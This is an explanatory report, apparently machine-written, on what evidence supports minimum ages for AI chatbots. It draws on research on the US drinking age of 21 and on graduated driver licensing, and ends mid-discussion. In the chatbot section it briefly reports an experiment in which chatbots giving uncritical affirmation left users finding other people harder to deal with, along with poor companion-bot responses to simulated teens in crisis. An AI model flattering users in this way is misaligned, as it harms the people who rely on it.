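# Minimum ages for drinking, driving and online services, and whether their evidence applies to AI chatbots

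## What a minimum age claims and how the claim can be tested

A minimum age is a rule that bars people below a stated age from a product or activity. Most countries set one for buying alcohol and another for driving, and since the late 1990s governments have set them for online services too. In late 2026 many legislators are deciding whether to set a minimum age for AI chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, and, if so, what it should be.

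US states introduced around 100 chatbot bills this year, and 16 had become law by the end of July, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). Many of the bills single out minors, meaning people under 18 unless a law says otherwise. Many children already use AI. In a June YouGov survey of 970 French people aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents, 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26% (Galissaire, 2026, *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*).

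### The product and the use

A companion chatbot is an AI system that a company builds or markets to act as a friend, partner or character in an ongoing relationship. Character.AI and Replika are the usual examples. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, describe such products as designed for "personalised, emotionally engaging interactions". A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, answers questions and does many kinds of tasks.

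People use companion chatbots and general-purpose chatbots for many of the same things. Companion use means using any chatbot for friendship, romance or emotional support, whatever its maker built it for. Among the French 11- and 12-year-olds who use generative AI, 14% said they confide in it. JCOTS cites a 2025 British survey of teenagers in which 78% named ChatGPT as their favourite "companion". It also cites a UK government study of people who turn to AI for emotional support, only 5% of whom used a product marketed for companionship. If those figures are roughly right, an age limit on companion chatbots alone would leave most companion use untouched. The companion label is still somewhat informative, since companion products did much worse than general-purpose ones when researchers posed as teenagers in crisis. But a legislator worried about dependence or bad advice on suicide has to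 address a kind of use by writing a rule about products.

Much therefore depends on how a law defines the systems it covers. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports that New York's new law covers systems that give "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs" but exempts tools confined to purposes such as customer service. The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act includes a duty to avoid designs likely to make children emotionally dependent, and Roeingh's *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026) notes that this duty extends to general conversational chatbots. McQue's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that companies are pressing states for wording that exempts some of their main products.

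### Bars, consent and stages

The term "age limit" covers several kinds of rule. A minimum age excludes everyone below it, even those with a parent's permission. A parental-consent age is the age below which a service needs a parent's agreement to deal with a child or use the child's data, such as 13 under the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Graduated access allows an activity in stages, with the riskiest parts last, as many places do with driving licences.

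A single proposal can combine a minimum age with a parental-consent age. In the European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*, members ask for a "minimum age" of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, but would allow 13- to 16-year-olds to use them with parental consent. In this report's terms, 16 is the parental-consent age and 13 is the minimum age.

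The Commission's KIDS Act is closer to graduated access. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, reports that children under 13 would have no access to social media. At 13 and 14 they could have a "mini account" managed by a parent, with few contacts and an hour's use a day, and at 15 they could have their own account. Design limits, including bans on infinite scroll and on messages from strangers, would apply until 18. The draft sets no such stages for chatbots, though it would turn AI companions off by default for minors.

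All of these rules need age assurance, which is any method of finding out a user's age, such as asking for a birth date, estimating age from a face or checking an identity document. The weaker methods are easy to fool. The stronger ones collect sensitive data from adults as well as children, because a service cannot identify the children without checking everybody.

### The six claims

A legislator who defends an age limit on the evidence is committed to six claims. The limit can fail on any of them.

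1. **Access causes harm.** The product itself has to do some damage. It is not enough that troubled people are drawn to it.

2. **The harm is greater below the line.** If a chatbot does as much damage at 30 as at 14, the sensible response is a safety rule for everyone. The usual argument for treating the young differently is psychosocial maturity: the ability to control impulses, resist peers and weigh the future, as distinct from reasoning ability. That argument is plausible for chatbots, but JCOTS found documented harms among adults as well as minors, and little research on minors specifically.

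3. **The rule reduces access.** People under the line have to use the product less than they would have without the rule. A child who types a false birth date, or borrows a brother's account, has not lost access.

4. **Less access means less harm, after displacement.** Displacement is harm or use that moves to another age, product or place instead of disappearing. A 15-year-old whom Character.AI turns away may take the same conversations to ChatGPT, or to an obscure app with no safeguards at all. The trouble may also just arrive a year later.

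5. **The benefits lost and the burdens on others are worth it.** Chatbots help with homework and answer questions that a teenager would rather not ask aloud. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues on these grounds against blanket bans, which would cut children off from useful tools. Adults who have to prove their age bear a cost too. Research can measure much of this, but how much lost help with algebra a prevented crisis is worth is a judgement of value.

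6. **This age does better than those next to it.** Showing that a limit of 16 beats no limit does not show that it beats 15 or 17. Raising the line from 15 to 16 mainly affects 15-year-olds, so the relevant comparison is between the harm it prevents among them and what they lose.

The last claim gets the least attention in public argument, though the choice of a specific age depends on it. JCOTS writes that most online rules rest on age thresholds "with little definitive support from child development research", and quotes the American Psychological Association's warning that age "is not a foolproof marker" of maturity. Any single age will shut out some people who would have been fine and admit some who will not be.

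### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

Comparing teenagers who use chatbots with those who do not can suggest that chatbots cause harm even when they don't. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely. Half of the lonely ones use a companion chatbot, and so do a tenth of the other 800, which makes 180 users. Suppose also that the chatbot has no effect, and that over the next year 30% of the lonely teenagers and 5% of the rest become depressed. Then 34 of the 180 users (19%) become depressed, compared with 66 of the 820 non-users (8%). The rate is more than twice as high among users only because a larger share of them were lonely to begin with.

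This is called selection, which means that people who choose a product already differ from those who don't. It can also mislead in the other direction, making a chatbot that helps lonely teenagers look harmful because its users started out much worse off. Researchers can ask about loneliness and adjust for it, but they can adjust only for what they measured.

Most current evidence on chatbots has this weakness. JCOTS adds that many of the studies are small or unrepresentative, most are short, and the products change so quickly that a finding about a 2022 chatbot may not hold for its 2024 version.

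Random assignment removes selection bias, because chance decides who uses what. JCOTS describes one experiment that randomly divided 3,000 people among different chatbots. Those who got uncritical affirmation later found it more of an effort to deal with other people. This is good evidence of cause, but it covers only one chatbot feature and one outcome. An ethics board is unlikely to let researchers assign 13-year-olds to use an AI girlfriend for two years.

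So researchers look for a natural experiment, which is a change made for other reasons that lets them compare people it affected with people it did not. A new law in only some states is one example. Age limits are a good source of natural experiments, and two research designs use them.

### Comparing people on either side of a birthday

Regression discontinuity compares people just below an age limit with people just above it. Teenagers a month short of 16 and those a month past it are, on average, much alike in maturity, schooling and family. If the law gives access only to the older group, a sudden difference between the two groups probably comes from that access.

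Suppose a country lets people use companion chatbots from their sixteenth birthday, and researchers count hospital visits for self-harm in each three-month band of age. In the four bands before the birthday they find 37, 38, 39 and 40 visits per 10,000 teenagers. The rate rises by 1 per band, so with no change at 16 they would expect 41 in the next band. They find 46, a jump of 5 visits per 10,000.

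Some teenagers use chatbots before they turn 16, and others don't start at 16. Suppose regular use rises from 20% just before the birthday to 50% just after it. That is 3,000 extra users in every 10,000 teenagers, and they account for 5 extra visits, or about 17 per 10,000 new users. This calculation is valid only if turning 16 affects self-harm through chatbot use alone. Where 16-year-olds can also get a driving licence or leave school, the jump in visits may combine the effects of several changes.

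The design provides direct evidence on whether access causes harm, and the jump in use is a check on whether the rule reduces access. If everyone ignores the age limit, use does not jump and the design cannot measure harm. It also measures the effect only at 16, so it provides no firm evidence about 12-year-olds, for whom the harm might be much greater or take another form. Finally, it cannot distinguish extra visits caused by being 16 from those caused by being new to the product. If newness is the cause, a limit of 17 would only postpone the visits.

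### Comparing places that changed the rule with places that did not

Difference-in-differences compares how an outcome changed in places where a rule changed with how it changed in places where the rule stayed the same. Suppose State A sets a minimum age of 16 for companion chatbots and State B sets none. Before the law, 20% of 13- to 15-year-olds in State A say they feel lonely most days, compared with 16% in State B. Two years later, the figures are 21% in State A and 20% in State B.

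Loneliness rose by 1 point in State A and by 4 points in State B. If State A would have followed the same path as State B without the law, the law kept loneliness there 3 points lower than it would have been. A careless reader could still conclude that the law was useless or harmful, because loneliness in State A went up and is still higher than in State B.

The comparison is valid only if the two states would have followed the same trend without the law, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe State A without its law, so researchers check whether the two states moved together in the years before it. They can also look at a group the law doesn't cover, such as 19-year-olds. If loneliness among State A's 19-year-olds also fell relative to State B's, something other than the age limit probably contributed. A common mistake is to credit the law with an improvement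 that would have happened anyway, because states tend to pass laws after an unusually bad year and the next year is often better.

This design suits the claim about displacement better than the birthday comparison does, provided that researchers choose a broad outcome, such as loneliness among all 13- to 15-year-olds, a measure that includes those who moved to another app. Complaints about companion chatbots are too narrow, because they would fall even if every complainant had gone elsewhere. If several states set different minimum ages, researchers could also begin to compare 15 with 16 or 17, though they would need enough teenagers in each state to detect what may be a small difference.

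Both designs need a rule already in force and a recorded outcome, so the first legislators to adopt a rule cannot have this kind of evidence about it. US researchers have had decades of such evidence on the drinking age of 21, but opportunities to study chatbot rules are only starting to appear. New York's restrictions take effect on January 1, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). They prohibit certain chatbot behaviours with under-18s but do not bar under-18s from using chatbots, so even clear evidence of their effects would not be evidence about a minimum age.

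### Ages that rest on something else

Many age limits have never had evidence that they work, and some did not need it. Europe's recent debate over social media includes several other reasons for setting one.

Compromise is the most visible influence on the ages in the EU Kids Act. *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that in July an expert panel backed by the European Commission's president recommended restrictions for under-13s. France wanted 15. Both ages were still under consideration three days before the announcement, according to *The Commission unveils its EU Kids Act on Thursday* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft uses both, allowing parent-run accounts from 13 and independent accounts from 15. The stages may be sensible, but the timing suggests bargaining more than a finding about 15-year-olds.

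The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* also argues for replacing diverging national rules with one age across the Union. An age of 14 would have served that purpose equally well, so long as everybody used it. Britain's government spoke of "setting a new normal for future generations" when it announced a limit of 16 in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s* (2026). A shared age has practical value because a parent can more easily refuse what no other child in the class has. That is also a claim about behaviour, and researchers could test it.

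Rights mostly act as a limit on minimum ages. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, France's Constitutional Council struck down a ban on social media for under-15s because it restricted free expression in a way that was not appropriate, necessary or proportionate. The court also found that the legislature had not protected privacy in the age checks the ban would require. A court that applies a test like this may well ask for evidence, since it is hard to call a restriction appropriate without some reason to think it works.

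The most important ground for chatbots is precaution, the principle that the law may act before there is proof when serious harm is possible and proof would take years. The KIDS Act follows this principle by requiring platforms to show that their services are safe, rather than requiring regulators to show that they are unsafe. JCOTS reasons similarly from the experience of social media, where policy waited on a causal question that researchers still have not settled. It concludes that the extreme harms to some chatbot users justify legislation now, but it recommends design rules, parental controls and incident reporting to build up the evidence, not a minimum age. Precaution can justify acting before the six claims have been tested, but it would support 14, 16 or 18 equally well, so a legislator who relies on it needs another reason to choose a particular age.

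## Measuring what an age limit does: the drinking age of 21

*Effects of Minimum Drinking Age Laws* (Wagenaar and Toomey, 2002) describes the drinking age as the most studied alcohol control policy in the United States. With that much research, most of the six claims can be quantified. Most states adopted the age of 21 in the 1930s, long before this research and without injury data. Many lowered it in the early 1970s for reasons that had little to do with injuries. In 1984 Congress, which by then had crash studies to draw on, pressed them to restore it.

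### Where the number came from

For centuries English common law treated people as adults from 21. Historians usually link the age to medieval knighthood, since a man of 21 could supposedly fight in heavy armour. American states inherited 21 as the age for voting and signing contracts. When the country repealed Prohibition in 1933 and left alcohol law to the states, legislatures that wanted a drinking age could adopt the existing age of adulthood.

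Miron and Tetelbaum (2009), in *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?*, count 32 states that chose a drinking age of 21 and 16 that chose a lower one, usually 18. Colorado set no age limit when it legalised alcohol. National figures for traffic deaths among 18- to 20-year-olds begin only in 1975, so nobody could have checked these choices against injuries.

The limits stayed in place until ideas about adulthood changed. The Twenty-Sixth Amendment gave 18-year-olds the vote in 1971, and 29 states lowered their drinking ages between 1970 and 1975, according to *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age* (Toomey, Rosenfeld and Wagenaar, 1996). Miron and Tetelbaum write that nobody fully understands why. One explanation is the Vietnam-era argument that a person old enough to die for the country is old enough to drink. Dee and Evans add that many people doubted that banning alcohol for young people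 worked (*Behavioral Policies and Teen Traffic Safety*, 2001).

Researchers soon reported more crashes among young drivers in the states that had lowered the age. Michigan went back to 21 in 1978, Illinois in 1980, Maryland in 1982 and New Jersey in 1983. Debate in Congress then centered on two multistate studies, one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, and one by the National Transportation Safety Board. Members cited them more than 50 times, according to a critic's count that Miron and Tetelbaum repeat.

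In July 1984 President Reagan signed the National Minimum Drinking Age Act, which directed the federal government to withhold highway money from any state that had not adopted a drinking age of 21 by October 1986. South Dakota sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), describing the threatened loss as a "relatively small financial inducement", too mild to count as compulsion. Justice O'Connor dissented, partly because she doubted that a uniform age of 21 would save as many lives as its supporters said. Wyoming was the last state to comply, in July 1988.

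The studies before Congress examined what happens when states let younger people buy alcohol. They supported a limit above 18 but were much less useful for choosing between 20 and 21. Most states had used 21 for decades, and a dozen had never lowered it, so it was the natural age to return to.

### Comparing states that moved with states that did not

The states changed their limits at different times and in both directions, which is close to ideal for difference-in-differences analysis. In one typical case, Massachusetts raised its drinking age from 18 to 20, and researchers compared its 18- and 19-year-old drivers with those in upstate New York. They counted fatal single-vehicle crashes at night, a common proxy for drunk driving, because many of these crashes involve alcohol and police did not test every driver. The count fell by 15% in Massachusetts, and by 31% relative to New York, according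 to the evidence tables in the Community Guide's *Reducing Alcohol-impaired Driving*.

Assuming parallel trends, at least half of that 31% is therefore a rise in New York that Massachusetts avoided. Wagenaar and Toomey's tables also show that the same research found no significant change in total fatal crashes or in how much teenagers said they drank.

One state's result could easily be due to chance, so reviews of many studies are more informative. Shults and colleagues' 2001 review for the Community Guide, a collection of evidence reviews for a US public health task force, covered 33 studies. In the 14 studies of a raised limit, crash outcomes fell by a median of 16%, according to Trenton Health Team's *Reducing Alcohol-Impaired Driving*. Public Health Law Research's *Setting Minimum Legal Drinking Age 21 Years* cites the same review but gives a median fall of 17% after states raised the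 age, and a median rise of 8% after they lowered it.

The most persuasive evidence is that crashes rose in states that lowered the drinking age in the 1970s, relative to states that did nothing, and fell after states raised it in the 1980s. Safer cars or better emergency care could explain the fall but not the rise.

The studies also became larger. *Raising the alcohol purchase age* used data from 1975 to 1984 on 159,262 drivers aged 16 to 24 in fatal crashes across the 48 mainland states. It estimated that a higher purchase age cut night-time involvement in fatal crashes by 13%, with a range of 8% to 18% across combinations of state, age and year.

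Wagenaar and Toomey instead counted how many analyses found each result. They collected 132 documents published between 1960 and 1999, containing 241 analyses. They rated an analysis as higher quality if it followed people or places over time, had a comparison group, and used either a random sample or complete records. Of 79 higher-quality analyses of crashes, 46 (58%) found significantly fewer crashes with a higher drinking age and none found significantly more.

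Counting results this way ignores the size of the effects, and many of the analyses reuse the same states and years, so the 46 findings represent far fewer than 46 independent tests. Journals are also more likely to publish significant results. Still, if the drinking age had no effect, chance should have produced about two significant results in each direction among 79 analyses. A solid finding that the limit caused crashes would have been surprising enough to get published.

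The evidence on drinking itself is weaker. Only 11 of 33 higher-quality analyses found less drinking with a higher drinking age, and one found more. This is probably partly because many of the analyses used statewide alcohol sales, and 18- to 20-year-olds buy only a small share of the alcohol sold in a state. Only six of the 64 analyses of college students were of higher quality, and none of the six found a significant effect.

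In 2008 a group of college presidents launched the Amethyst Initiative, which argued that the drinking age of 21 drives student drinking out of sight and makes it more dangerous. More than 100 presidents and other officials eventually signed (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2011, *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health*).

### The jump at the twenty-first birthday

By then every state had a limit of 21, so researchers could no longer compare states with different limits. Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin instead looked for a jump in the death rate at the 21st birthday.

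The chapter *Regression Discontinuity Designs* in the econometrics textbook *Mastering 'Metrics*, by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, analyzes Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin's data on deaths of young Americans between 1997 and 2003. It graphs annual deaths per 100,000 people for each 30-day band of age, from two years before the twenty-first birthday to two years after.

Death rates fall slowly through these years, as people become more careful. The calculation first fits a line to the points before 21 and extends it to the birthday. That gives the death rate that 21-year-olds would have had if nothing changed, which is about 92. A line through the points after 21 starts at about 99. Angrist and Pischke estimate both lines at once with a single equation:

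M = α + ρD + γa

Here M is the death rate at age a, and D is 0 before the birthday and 1 after it. The constant α sets the overall level, and the slope γ is the steady change in risk as people get older. The term ρ is the jump that remains after allowing for the slope, estimated at 7.7 deaths per 100,000 people per year. The average rate in these data is around 95, so the jump is an increase of about 8%, or roughly one extra death a year for every 13,000 people who have just gained legal access.

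Fitting a straight line to a curved trend can make it look as if there is a jump, so an estimate like this can depend on the shape of the lines. Letting the trend curve, and curve differently on each side of 21, raises the estimate to about 9.5. The reanalysis *MLDA Regression Discontinuity* gets between 9.6 and 9.8 when it uses only people within a year of the birthday. It is reassuring that the simplest version gives the smallest estimate.

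Breaking the jump down by cause of death is a better check, because alcohol should kill young people mainly through crashes and other injuries and should have almost no immediate effect on cancer deaths. The same reanalysis does this using straight trend lines. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be chance.

| Cause of death | Jump at 21 (deaths per 100,000 a year) | Standard error |
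|---|---|---|
| All causes | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| Motor vehicle crashes | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Suicide | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Other external causes, except homicide | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Internal causes, mainly disease | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Homicide | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Crashes account for about three-fifths of the jump and suicide for nearly a quarter. Disease hardly moves, as it should if alcohol is responsible.

Researchers also need to check whether anything else changes at 21. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use*, a study of fatally injured drivers, raises the possibility that people drink differently because they leave college or start full-time work at around that age. These changes are unlikely to produce a sharp jump at 21, because people don't all make them on their 21st birthday.

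Guns are a more serious problem for the birthday comparison. During the years studied, federal law barred licensed dealers from selling handguns to people under 21, so people became able to buy handguns from dealers at the same age as alcohol. DeSimone, in *Alcohol-Induced Deaths & the Minimum Legal Drinking Age*, found that gun suicides accounted for the jump in suicides at 21 throughout the period, and that the jump shrank substantially after the financial crisis. Alcohol may well contribute to those deaths, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of handgun access. The estimate for crashes is larger and does not have this weakness.

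Deaths are also only a small part of the harm. *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Morbidity in the United States* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2017) uses hospital records from several states and finds that emergency department visits rise at 21 by 71.3 per 10,000 people per year, and hospital admissions by 8.4. Compared with the mortality estimate, that is roughly 90 extra emergency visits for each extra death. *Alcohol Use and Assault* (Hu, 2025) applies the same method to violence.

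Applying the birthday estimate to 18-year-olds assumes that they would respond in much the same way as 21-year-olds. Carpenter and Dobkin's 2011 review supports that assumption with separate evidence from earlier changes in state law. According to Conversable Economist's summary, *The Case Against Reducing the Drinking Age* (2011), those changes and the jump in deaths at 21 both suggest that lowering the limit to 18 would lead to about 8 extra deaths a year for every 100,000 people aged 18 to 20, or 800 for every ten million.

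The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than another study of either kind would be. A hidden trend in the states that changed their laws could bias the first method's results, but it would not produce a jump at people's 21st birthdays in 1999.

### A limit that many people break

People under 21 can often get alcohol despite the limit. In studies from the 1980s and 1990s tabulated by Wagenaar and Toomey, 44% to 97% of underage attempts to buy alcohol succeeded in one study of parts of New York State and Washington, DC, and 59% succeeded in another of 16 New Jersey cities. At one university, 46% of sociology students surveyed admitted using false identification. Most teenagers said that alcohol was easy to get, usually from older friends, siblings or parties.

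An age limit can be useful even if it only reduces access. In *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, Carpenter and Dobkin (2007) found that the number of days on which people drink rises by 21% at the twenty-first birthday, and the death rate by 9%. People just under 21 therefore drink on about a sixth fewer days than people just over it, and even this limited reduction has a visible effect on deaths.

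Even that sixth may be too high, because people who drink under 21 are breaking the law and have a reason to understate how much they drink. Some of the jump in reported drinking at 21 could therefore come from more honest answers. Death certificates do not have this problem, so the mortality estimate is more reliable than the consumption estimate.

State comparisons also find only a small effect on drinking. Miron and Tetelbaum, using an annual survey of high school seniors, found that a limit of 18 was associated with almost 4% more students drinking and about 3% more drinking heavily. Deaths can fall by more than drinking does if a limit mainly reduces dangerous drinking. Evidence from Canada, where the limit is 18 or 19 depending on the province, provides some support for this. Carpenter, Dobkin and Warman found that the Canadian limits reduce extreme drinking among men and deaths among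 young men, with much smaller effects on deaths among women.

Enforcement also affects how easily people under 21 can buy alcohol. Underage purchase attempts in Denver succeeded 59% of the time before a police campaign and 28% of the time after it. The American evidence therefore comes from a limit that shops and police enforced moderately and unevenly, and strict enforcement might save more lives than the studies found.

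### The states that Congress pushed

The most damaging criticism of the state comparisons is that states choose their own laws. Michigan raised its drinking age in 1978 because people there were worried about drunk driving. A state where people had that worry probably also had more police checks, more publicity and more parents taking away car keys. Researchers who compare Michigan with a state that didn't raise its drinking age may credit the higher age with the effects of all these changes.

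Miron and Tetelbaum used the 1984 Act to avoid this problem. States that raised their limits only to keep their highway money were not responding to local concern, so their increases are closer to a natural experiment. If the limit itself saves lives, it should do so in those states too.

They began by reproducing an earlier, well-regarded estimate that a drinking age of 21 reduced traffic deaths among 18- to 20-year-olds by about 11% from 1977 to 1992, and got 11.7%. Extending the data to 2005 and adding controls for miles driven and for a stricter blood-alcohol limit lowered the estimate to 8%. When they removed four states that had acted before Congress did (Illinois, Maryland, Michigan and New Jersey), it fell to 3.5% and was no longer statistically significant. For states that changed after 1984, it was under 1%. Even in the early states, deaths fell by about 17% in the year of the change,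 but the effect had mostly gone within two years.

Results also varied widely from state to state. Of the 38 states that raised the age during the period, nine had significantly fewer deaths, five had significantly more, and 24 had no significant change, even by a lenient test.

This is a serious challenge to the large official figures. The federal road safety agency's estimate that the limit of 21 had saved 21,887 lives by 2002 assumes an effect in every state. But the results for the reluctant states, which changed after 1984, are imprecise. Their estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from about 8% fewer deaths to 6% more. That range rules out a very large benefit but not a moderate one.

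In the model, limits of 19, 20 and 21 also appear, oddly, to increase deaths among drivers aged 17 and under, by 7% to 10%. Miron and Tetelbaum suggest that when the legal age is further off, 17-year-olds may be more willing to break the law, or police attention may be spread too thinly. Either could be true, but the result may also reflect something else that happened in those states. If so, the model's estimate for 18- to 20-year-olds may be wrong too.

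The birthday comparison mostly avoids this dispute because it does not depend on which states raised their drinking age or why. The legal age was 21 in every state for the people in the study, who turned 21 between 1997 and 2003. Miron and Tetelbaum accept that Carpenter and Dobkin found a jump at 21, but they object that it might have appeared at any age at which people suddenly gained access to alcohol.

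More recent evidence from New Zealand, which lowered its alcohol purchase age from 20 to 18 in December 1999, is mixed. *Minimum Purchasing Age for Alcohol and Traffic Crash Injuries Among 15- to 19-Year-Olds in New Zealand* (Kypri et al., 2006) found that crash injuries rose among teenagers relative to people aged 20 to 24. *Does Changing the Legal Drinking Age Influence Youth Behaviour?* (Boes and Stillman, 2013) found no increase in teenagers' alcohol-related crashes or in average drinking, but it did find more alcohol-related hospital admissions among 15- to 19-year-olds.

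Part of the trouble is that one country changed its law once, so the answer depends heavily on the comparison group. There is no second set of places that changed the law in the opposite direction to test the result against. American researchers had dozens of states to compare.

### Deaths prevented and deaths postponed

The economists Peter Asch and David Levy argued in the late 1980s that the danger comes from being new to drinking. People learn how much they can drink, and that they should not drive afterwards, partly by drinking and by watching their friends. If so, a higher limit makes people learn at 21 what they would have learned at 18, and some of the deaths are displaced to a later age.

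Dee and Evans found some support for the idea that new drinkers are dangerous at any age in the pattern of deaths by age. In 1977, twelve states had kept a limit of 21 since at least 1971, and another twelve had kept a limit of 18. In the states with a limit of 18, the risk of dying in a car peaked at 18 and then fell with each year of age. In the states with a limit of 21, it also peaked at 18 and fell until 20, but it rose again at 21 before falling. The second peak came at the age when people in those states could first drink legally.

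They then tested the idea by comparing the death rates of people aged 22 to 24, who could all drink legally, according to the limit in force when those people were 18. People who had lived under a limit of 19 had 7.5% fewer deaths at 22 and 8.9% fewer at 23 than people who had lived under a limit of 21.

Multiplying each percentage by the average number of deaths in the age group gives a rough estimate of the net effect. A limit of 19 meant about 3.6 more deaths at ages 18 and 19, and about 3.9 fewer at 22 and 23. On these figures, raising the limit from 19 to 21 didn't reduce total deaths and only postponed them by a few years.

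That would be a serious result if it held up, but there are good reasons to doubt it. The sum leaves out 20-year-olds, whom the higher limit also stopped from drinking legally. And if early experience protects people, those who could drink from 18 should have benefited at least as much as those who had to wait until 19. Dee and Evans found a smaller, statistically insignificant effect for those who could drink from 18. They suggest that 19-year-olds may learn faster because they live away from their parents, and they describe the evidence for displacement from a limit of 18 as only suggestive.

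Other researchers found the opposite. Kaestner and Yarnoff compared adults by how long they had been able to drink legally in their youth. Men who could always drink legally consumed 20% to 30% more alcohol as adults than men who never could, and had 10% more fatal accidents. Women showed no meaningful difference. Toomey and colleagues also reported that people who grew up under a higher limit drank less after they turned 21. This evidence suggests that early legal access does more to form a drinking habit than to teach people to drink safely, and that the limit's benefits continue after people turn 21.

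Movendi International's *Consistent Minimum Legal Alcohol Consumption Age Laws Reduce Long-Term Alcohol Harm* describes a 2026 study that followed states over a longer period. States that had raised their limits steadily had the lowest drinking rates in later life, and states that had raised and lowered them had the highest. But the states with steady increases also had the most alcohol-related injury deaths among people over 30. Movendi, which campaigns against alcohol, attributes those deaths to the states' early leniency. It is at least as likely that the groups of states differ in road conditions, incomes and drinking culture, and that the results decades later partly reflect those differences.

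Deaths spike on and just after the twenty-first birthday, by about 100 above the usual 150 or so per day of age, and nothing similar happens at 20 or 22. The death rate also stays above the old trend long after the birthday, which suggests that the effect isn't only from birthday parties, which a limit of 22 would just postpone. In Angrist and Pischke's model, there are still about 5 extra deaths per 100,000 at age 23. They warn that an estimate so far from the cutoff is speculative, since nobody can observe 23-year-olds who are still barred from drinking.

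A drinking age of 21 probably delays some deaths instead of preventing them, but nobody has measured this well. The limit seems unlikely to only delay deaths, given the adult drinking data and the persistence of the extra deaths. Delaying a death from 19 to 23 still gives a person four more years, but preventing it gives them fifty or more.

### Why researchers could measure this limit

Toomey and colleagues counted at least 70 studies of the drinking age by 1996. There were so many mainly because states kept archives of crash records and many changed their limits twice within about fifteen years, rather than because alcohol is unusually dangerous.

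Deaths in cars were easy to count because each was a definite event, and governments recorded every one with its date, time and place. These records did not depend on anyone's memory or candour, so researchers in the 1980s could use them to measure what had happened before they began studying the question. Where states had only surveys of drinking, the results were much less clear.

Death certificates also include the date of birth, so Carpenter and Dobkin could sort deaths by days from a birthday. With ages only in whole years, they could not have distinguished the birthday-party deaths from the steadier increase, and the gradual decline in risk from 20 to 22 would have partly hidden the jump at 21.

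Beer had about the same effect on a driver's reactions in 1988 as in 1970, so researchers could pool decades of data without adjusting for changes in the product. Cars, roads and drink-driving laws did change, which is why Miron and Tetelbaum's controls matter. But those changes affected drivers of all ages, and researchers could account for most of them by using comparison groups.

Finally, the laws differed from place to place, and deaths were common enough for researchers to detect the effect. Even with national data, the estimated jump of 7.7 deaths per 100,000 has a margin of error of nearly 3 either way, so a study of one medium-sized state could easily have missed it. If Congress had set the drinking age at 21 nationwide in 1933, researchers could not have compared states, and the evidence would rest entirely on what changes at the 21st birthday.

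### Whether 21 is better than 20 or 22

This evidence doesn't show that 21 is the best age. Few states ever used a limit of 20, and there is no data on a limit of 22. Dee and Evans estimated that traffic deaths among 18- and 19-year-olds were 3.3% higher under a limit of 20 than under 21, but the standard error was 4.8 points, so the true difference could be anything from 6% lower to 13% higher. Miron and Tetelbaum found that limits of 19 and 20 were statistically indistinguishable from 18, which would make 21 the only effective limit. They find this odd and note that it may only reflect the small number of states.

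The jump in deaths at 21 measures the harm at that age but does not show where to set the limit. It suggests that a limit of 22 would prevent about eight deaths a year per 100,000 people aged 21, provided that the added danger would not just move to age 22. The same reasoning would then support a limit of 23. A legislator who considered only deaths would keep raising the limit until reaching an age at which legal drinking caused no extra deaths, and no study has found that age.

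The harms of drinking have to be weighed against its benefits, since most 21-year-olds who drink enjoy it and come to no harm. Carpenter and Dobkin tried to compare the two in dollars by estimating the cost of the deaths and injuries caused by each drink. For 18- to 20-year-olds, Conversable Economist reports their estimate as $15 a drink in risk to the drinker and $2.63 in harm to other people. A young person who understood the risk probably wouldn't pay that much for a beer. But about 85% of the cost falls on the drinker, so the argument for barring legal adults from drinking at 18, 19 or 20 depends mostly on the judgement that the law should protect them from themselves.

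## Separating age from inexperience: graduated driver licensing

The extra deaths at 21 could come from being young or from being new to legal drinking. Driving raises the same question, and researchers have answered it much better, because licensing offices record when each driver started as well as when they were born. This research supports graduated driver licensing, in which new drivers first drive with a supervising adult, then alone but not late at night or with several friends in the car, and finally without special limits.

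American drivers aged 16 to 19 crash more than four times as often per mile as drivers aged 20 and over, according to *Teenagers*, Weast's research summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). But most Americans learn to drive in their teens, so many teenage drivers are both young and new. A higher licensing age will prevent the crashes if 16-year-olds crash because they are immature. If they crash because they have only just started driving, it will delay the dangerous first months, and a safer way of starting would do more good.

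### Crash rates month by month

Annual crash rates hide how quickly new drivers improve. In *Changes in collision rates among novice drivers during the first months*, Mayhew, Simpson and Pak (2003) tracked new drivers' collisions in each month after licensing. The rate was 41% lower by the seventh month and 60% lower by the twenty-fourth, according to the summary in the National Academies' *The Anatomy of Crashes Involving Young Drivers* (2007). Drivers mature too little in six months to explain the early drop, so most of it probably comes from practice.

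Driving less once the novelty wears off is unlikely to fully explain why beginners crash less over time, because their crash rate per mile also falls. The National Academies report 3.2 crashes per 10,000 miles over a beginner's first 250 miles, and 1.3 by 750 miles. Attitudes may change along with skill. In *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018) followed newly qualified drivers, who reported changes in their thrill-seeking as well as in their ability.

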